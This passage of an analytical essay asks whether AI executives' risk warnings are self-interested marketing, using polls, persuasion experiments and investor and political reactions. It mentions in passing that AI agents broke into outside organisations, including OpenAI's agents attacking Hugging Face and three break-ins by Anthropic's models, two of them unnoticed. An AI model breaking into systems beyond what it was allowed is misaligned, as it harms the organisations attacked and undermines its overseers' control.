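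Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Kahn thought Sacks was exaggerating the effect on competition, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. But he conceded that the big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

On Baker's complaint, Amodei denied that warnings were the main reason people disliked AI. Willison (2026) quotes him calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and saying that ordinary people always suspect companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought cheerful advertising would not help, since most people already find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He wrote that the fairest criticism of Anthropic and its competitors was that they had not yet delivered the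 benefits they had promised.

When the Associated Press asked about motives in September, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is a reasonable reply to Marcus, since Amodei was warning Congress about bioweapons three years before Anthropic filed to sell shares. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its pause in training, which was a sacrifice for the company. But OpenAI paused because its own agents had misbehaved, so the pause is better evidence about its caution after an accident than about its reasons for warning the public.

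### How much the public trusts the companies

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that the warnings those leaders issue are not good marketing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3 per cent of Americans trusted them a lot, 21 per cent some, 29 per cent not so much and 45 per cent not at all. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

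The interviews took place two weeks after Amodei called for slower progress and Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed the idea. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown, and 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The warnings had therefore reached the public without producing much trust, though trust might have been even lower without them.

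The published results also allow some comparison between companies, although each pollster asked something different.

| Company | Reputation among 100 well-known companies, early 2026 | Leader | Voters' net view of the leader, May 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 34 who distrust the leader on AI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15th | Dario Amodei | -33 | 76% |
| OpenAI | 68th | Sam Altman | -51 | 69% |
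| Meta | – | Mark Zuckerberg | -66 | 71% |
| Google | – | Sundar Pichai | – | 74% |
| xAI | – | Elon Musk | – | 70% |
| Microsoft | – | Satya Nadella | -3 | 65% |

Anthropic, which warns about AI's risks, did well in the reputation ranking that Axios (2026) published in May, but its warnings may not be the reason. Harris asked people to rate only companies they said they knew at least fairly well, and in early 2026 many of the people who knew Anthropic well were probably its users. The score also covers several aspects of reputation, including character and business performance, so a company could do well because people like its products.

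Axios (2026), Harris's partner on the survey, says each person rated three companies on seven aspects of reputation, whereas The Harris Poll says each rated two companies on six aspects. With 18,523 people and 100 companies, two ratings each would produce about 370 ratings per company and three would produce about 556. Harris reports samples of 325, so two companies per person seems more likely. A sample of 325 is too small to separate 15th place from 20th, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much too large to be sampling error.

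The voters' views come from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion. Its pollster contacted 1,566 registered voters in early May. They disliked Amodei less than Altman or Zuckerberg, but far more than Nadella, who rarely features in arguments about catastrophe. They also viewed Anthropic negatively, by at least 20 points. When the pollster asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10 per cent. Google's chief executive talks more about missing out on AI than about the dangers of building it, so the company's small lead does not seem to come from a reputation for candour.

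Young adults ranked Amodei and Altman in the opposite order. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" (Wilkins 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). About 76 per cent distrusted Amodei, more than distrusted Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg (Financial Express, *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*). This may be partly because fewer respondents had heard of him. Nadella's 35 per cent trust and 65 per cent distrust add up to 100, which suggests that the survey had no "don't know" option. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have picked "don't trust".

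The executive who warns most therefore has no consistent advantage in these surveys. The surveys also measure trust in general, and a warning might convince people that AI is dangerous without making them like the person who gave it.

### What the warnings did to opinion about AI

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to Claims Journal, nearly eight in ten wanted the companies to slow down or stop. Asked to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, so respondents were not simply repeating the executives' worst fears.

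Readers of such polls can easily confuse wanting companies to do more about safety with wanting to hear executives talk about extinction. A voter could support strict testing and still regard a chief executive's speech as a sales pitch. In a poll of 2,064 adults in May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that large majorities thought AI companies promoted AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance medicine or make tasks easier. People who already expect AI companies to act out of self-interest will probably see it in their warnings too.

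It is also unclear whether the warnings changed many minds about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although several companies had admitted to break-ins by their agents between the two polls. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, but with samples of this size, a three-point rise could easily be chance.

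Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65 per cent in March. Baker attributes this hostility to warnings about AI, but electricity bills are another possible explanation. Half of the voters in the Veleonis survey mentioned electricity, water or other environmental costs when they discussed data centres. When they described how AI might help or harm them, 34 per cent mentioned job losses and 32 per cent misinformation. Executives may have contributed to the fear about jobs. Amodei predicted the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, and Axios thinks such predictions are adding to public unease. Warnings about jobs may therefore have done more to turn people against AI than warnings about extinction.

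Coxon's resignation post attracted far more attention than other warnings. It had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half and prompted many members of Congress to call for new rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which added that Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years. Coxon had given up money to say it, which may have made him more believable than a chief executive. The timing also helped, because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was still recent. If audiences respond mainly to speakers with something to lose, companies gain less from warnings than their critics suppose.

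### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested Whittaker's and Shoker's complaint more directly. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today, or as beneficial, then said how much various dangers worried them. If attention to one danger came at the expense of another, people who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about present harms.

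The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that people fear human misuse more than rogue agents.

The experiments measured what individuals said shortly after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these results count against a simple version of the distraction theory but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A parliamentary committee that spends eight of its ten hearing days a year on extinction has to neglect something else, even if every member still cares about surveillance. Shoker's criticism is mainly about what gets discussed and regulated, so the experiments do little to weaken it.

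Her criticism still needs evidence of cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether talk of extinction produced the effect claimed in each. Some critics say, for example, that such talk brought in hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also notes that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to promote one kind as a distraction.

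### Experiments on silence

Saying nothing about risks would hurt a company if audiences assumed the worst about silence, as the unravelling argument predicts. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each pair of volunteers, one saw a whole number from one to five and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first volunteer earned more for a high one.

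In theory, everyone with a number above one should report it, so that silence always means one. In practice, people reported high numbers but often withheld low ones, and their partners overestimated the withheld numbers. For example, if people hide every one and half of the twos, the hidden numbers average about 1.3. A partner who guesses two after every silence is then too high by about 0.7 on average, in the silent players' favor.

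The guessers erred most when they did not learn the true number after each round. The public almost never gets such feedback about AI. Someone who buys a noisy washing machine from a vague advertisement will notice the noise and may be more suspicious of the next advertisement, but a reader of a system card with no bioweapons results may never find out whether the developer had any. The guessers could also see that their partner had chosen to say nothing, while most customers of an AI company do not know which tests are missing.

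Other differences suggest that silence may work less well for AI companies than it did in the experiment. The players had no journalists, competitors or safety institutes to tell them what silence meant, whereas AI customers do, if they pay attention. The stakes in the experiment were also small, and people might be warier of silence about a danger to their lives. Still, the experiment suggests that a company with bad news often gains by keeping quiet, which critics who think warnings are profitable tend to overlook.

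### Experiments on admitting faults

Researchers call an advertisement two-sided if it mentions the product's drawbacks. Martin Eisend combined the results of many studies in *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) and found that admitting a drawback tends to make the advertiser more credible. Daniel O'Keefe's earlier review, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), covered politics and other subjects as well as advertising. In general, messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it. Those that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive, though O'Keefe did not find this effect in advertising.

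An AI company could use this result cynically by saying "AI could be catastrophic, and we are the people who know how to build it safely", which raises an objection and answers it. Hubinger left an objection unanswered when he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so he may have gained credibility for himself without helping his employer to persuade anyone. O'Keefe's effects were small, however, and the drawbacks that advertisers admit to are usually minor, such as a narrow choice of colours. People may not respond in the same way to a product that might kill them.

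Organisations can also soften bad news by announcing it before somebody else does, which lawyers and public relations researchers call stealing thunder. In a 1993 study by Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, mock jurors treated a defendant more leniently if his own lawyer, rather than the prosecutor, told them about his previous convictions. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported a similar result for an organisation in crisis. When the organisation broke the news itself, people found it more credible and thought the crisis less serious.

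Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins itself in July 2026, whereas Hugging Face announced the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. But these experiments compare hearing the news from the organisation with hearing it from somebody else, and a company may hope that the news never gets out. Suppose Pellworth would lose 10 points of reputation if it confessed to an incident, 20 if a journalist found out, and none if the incident stayed secret. Confessing is then better for its reputation only if the chance of discovery is above one half. Two of the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so a purely selfish company in Anthropic's position might well have kept quiet.

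None of the experiments on silence or on admitting faults had an AI company as the speaker. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show 1,000 people a warning from a named company about its own model, and another 1,000 an ordinary product announcement from the same company. If 30 per cent of those who saw the warning and 24 per cent of the others said they trusted the company, the six-point difference would exceed the margin of error of about four points. The researchers would also have to ask whether people wanted to buy the product and whether they wanted stricter laws, because a warning could raise trust but reduce sales. They would still learn little about investors or ministers, who are too few and too busy to recruit in thousands.

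### Customers after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic acted on a stated concern when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products (The Washington Times, 2026). If other customers had objected as strongly, Anthropic's sales should have fallen.

By August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. The refusal did not ruin the company, but we can't tell from sales figures whether it helped. Kahn attributes part of the growth to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and businesses that buy those mostly care whether they write good software. If the refusal had driven away a tenth of Anthropic's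 potential customers, growth this fast would have hidden the loss.

Anthropic placed 15th in the 2026 Harris ranking, and Republicans and Democrats rated it almost equally. These results are limited evidence that customers approved, because Harris had not included the company before, so there is no earlier score for comparison. The interviews also ended on 3 March, too early to capture more than a first reaction. By May, voters in the Veleonis survey had a clearly negative view of the company, although differences between the two surveys probably explain much of the contrast in results.

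The dispute is an imperfect test of how people respond to warnings, because those who admired Anthropic's stand on weapons and surveillance may have had no opinion about the risk of human extinction.

### Investors before the share sales

Critics often say that frightening talk attracts investors because it makes a product sound powerful. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) calls such talk an effective message for raising money but a scary one for consumers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Kahn, or about 20 times its yearly revenue at that month's pace.

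Fast growth is enough to explain that price. A company whose sales rise sevenfold in eight months would command a high price even if its chief executive never warned about AI. To separate the effect of warnings from that of growth, one would have to see how investors responded to a warning issued without other news. That was impossible in June 2026, because the two companies' papers on self-improving AI coincided with their new models, their share filings and, as Stan noted, offers of free tools for developers.

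Researchers could run a better test if the companies' shares were publicly traded. Suppose Pellworth's shares fall 3 per cent on the day of a frightening speech while the shares of similar companies fall 2.5 per cent. The speech may have lowered Pellworth's value by about half a per cent, although a single day's prices could easily be misleading and researchers would want data from dozens of speeches. Without a public share price, outsiders see a valuation only when a company raises money, which may be months after a warning.

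Warnings could also scare off investors. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) argues that companies may regret alarming the public once shareholders expect steady quarterly growth. It cites CNBC's count of 48 data centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. It also reports that Altman dismissed Amodei's warning of an employment crisis as "fear-based marketing". Amodei had given the warning just after Anthropic announced a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it.

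### Hostility from the White House

Sacks's theory predicts that Anthropic's warnings would win it helpful rules. By the autumn of 2026, they had won it very little at the federal level. The administration had publicly attacked the company, ordered agencies to drop its products and briefly restricted one of its models. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the end of September, he announced a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, in place of new federal rules. A voluntary agreement would do little to shut out competitors, though it may have pleased companies that dislike regulation.

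Warnings were probably only part of the reason for the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had also supported state laws that the White House opposed, refused the Pentagon's terms and paid for political campaigns on the opposing side. In 2025, Sacks was attacking Anthropic while Altman was telling Congress that government approval of models would be disastrous. OpenAI's more reassuring tone may have helped it, but its leaders also had closer political ties to the administration's supporters, so tone alone does not explain the difference in treatment.

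Some states were more receptive to the warnings. The Los Angeles Times reported that Democratic governors hurried to show they took the warnings seriously, and California and Illinois already had safety laws. Sacks could reasonably reply that a regulatory capture strategy might succeed state by state, though California's law mostly exempts small companies.

### A profitable warning can still be true

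Even if warnings do pay, contrary to much of this evidence, that would not show whether they are accurate or sincere. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about fires, but houses do burn down. Its advertisements may exaggerate the danger, and its managers may sincerely believe them. Fire records would show how often houses burn, and AI companies' warnings likewise have to be checked against evidence about the risks themselves.

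A warning is less informative when the company profits from giving it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a certain danger is serious, and that Pellworth will warn the public nine times in ten if it is. If false alarms lose Pellworth money, it might warn only one time in ten when the danger is not serious. A warning should then raise a listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. If false alarms are profitable, Pellworth might warn six times in ten when the danger is not serious, and the same warning should raise the estimate only to about 27 per cent. The listener should still be slightly more worried than before.

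People can also come to believe what benefits them without being dishonest. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it first has a reason to join a company like Anthropic, while someone who thinks the danger is silly will probably work elsewhere. So the company ends up with leaders who sincerely hold the belief its strategy depends on. They may hold it too firmly, because giving it up would mean admitting they had spent years on the wrong plan. Investors who put money into fast growth are under similar pressure to find the warnings ridiculous.

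Amodei's conduct since Sacks's attack in October 2025 is modest evidence that he means what he says. He kept warning about AI while the federal government turned against his company, and he asked for tougher rules after it had stopped using Anthropic's products. An executive who cared only about sales to the government would have stopped warning, though Amodei may have judged that other audiences mattered more, such as state lawmakers or the worried researchers Anthropic wants to hire.
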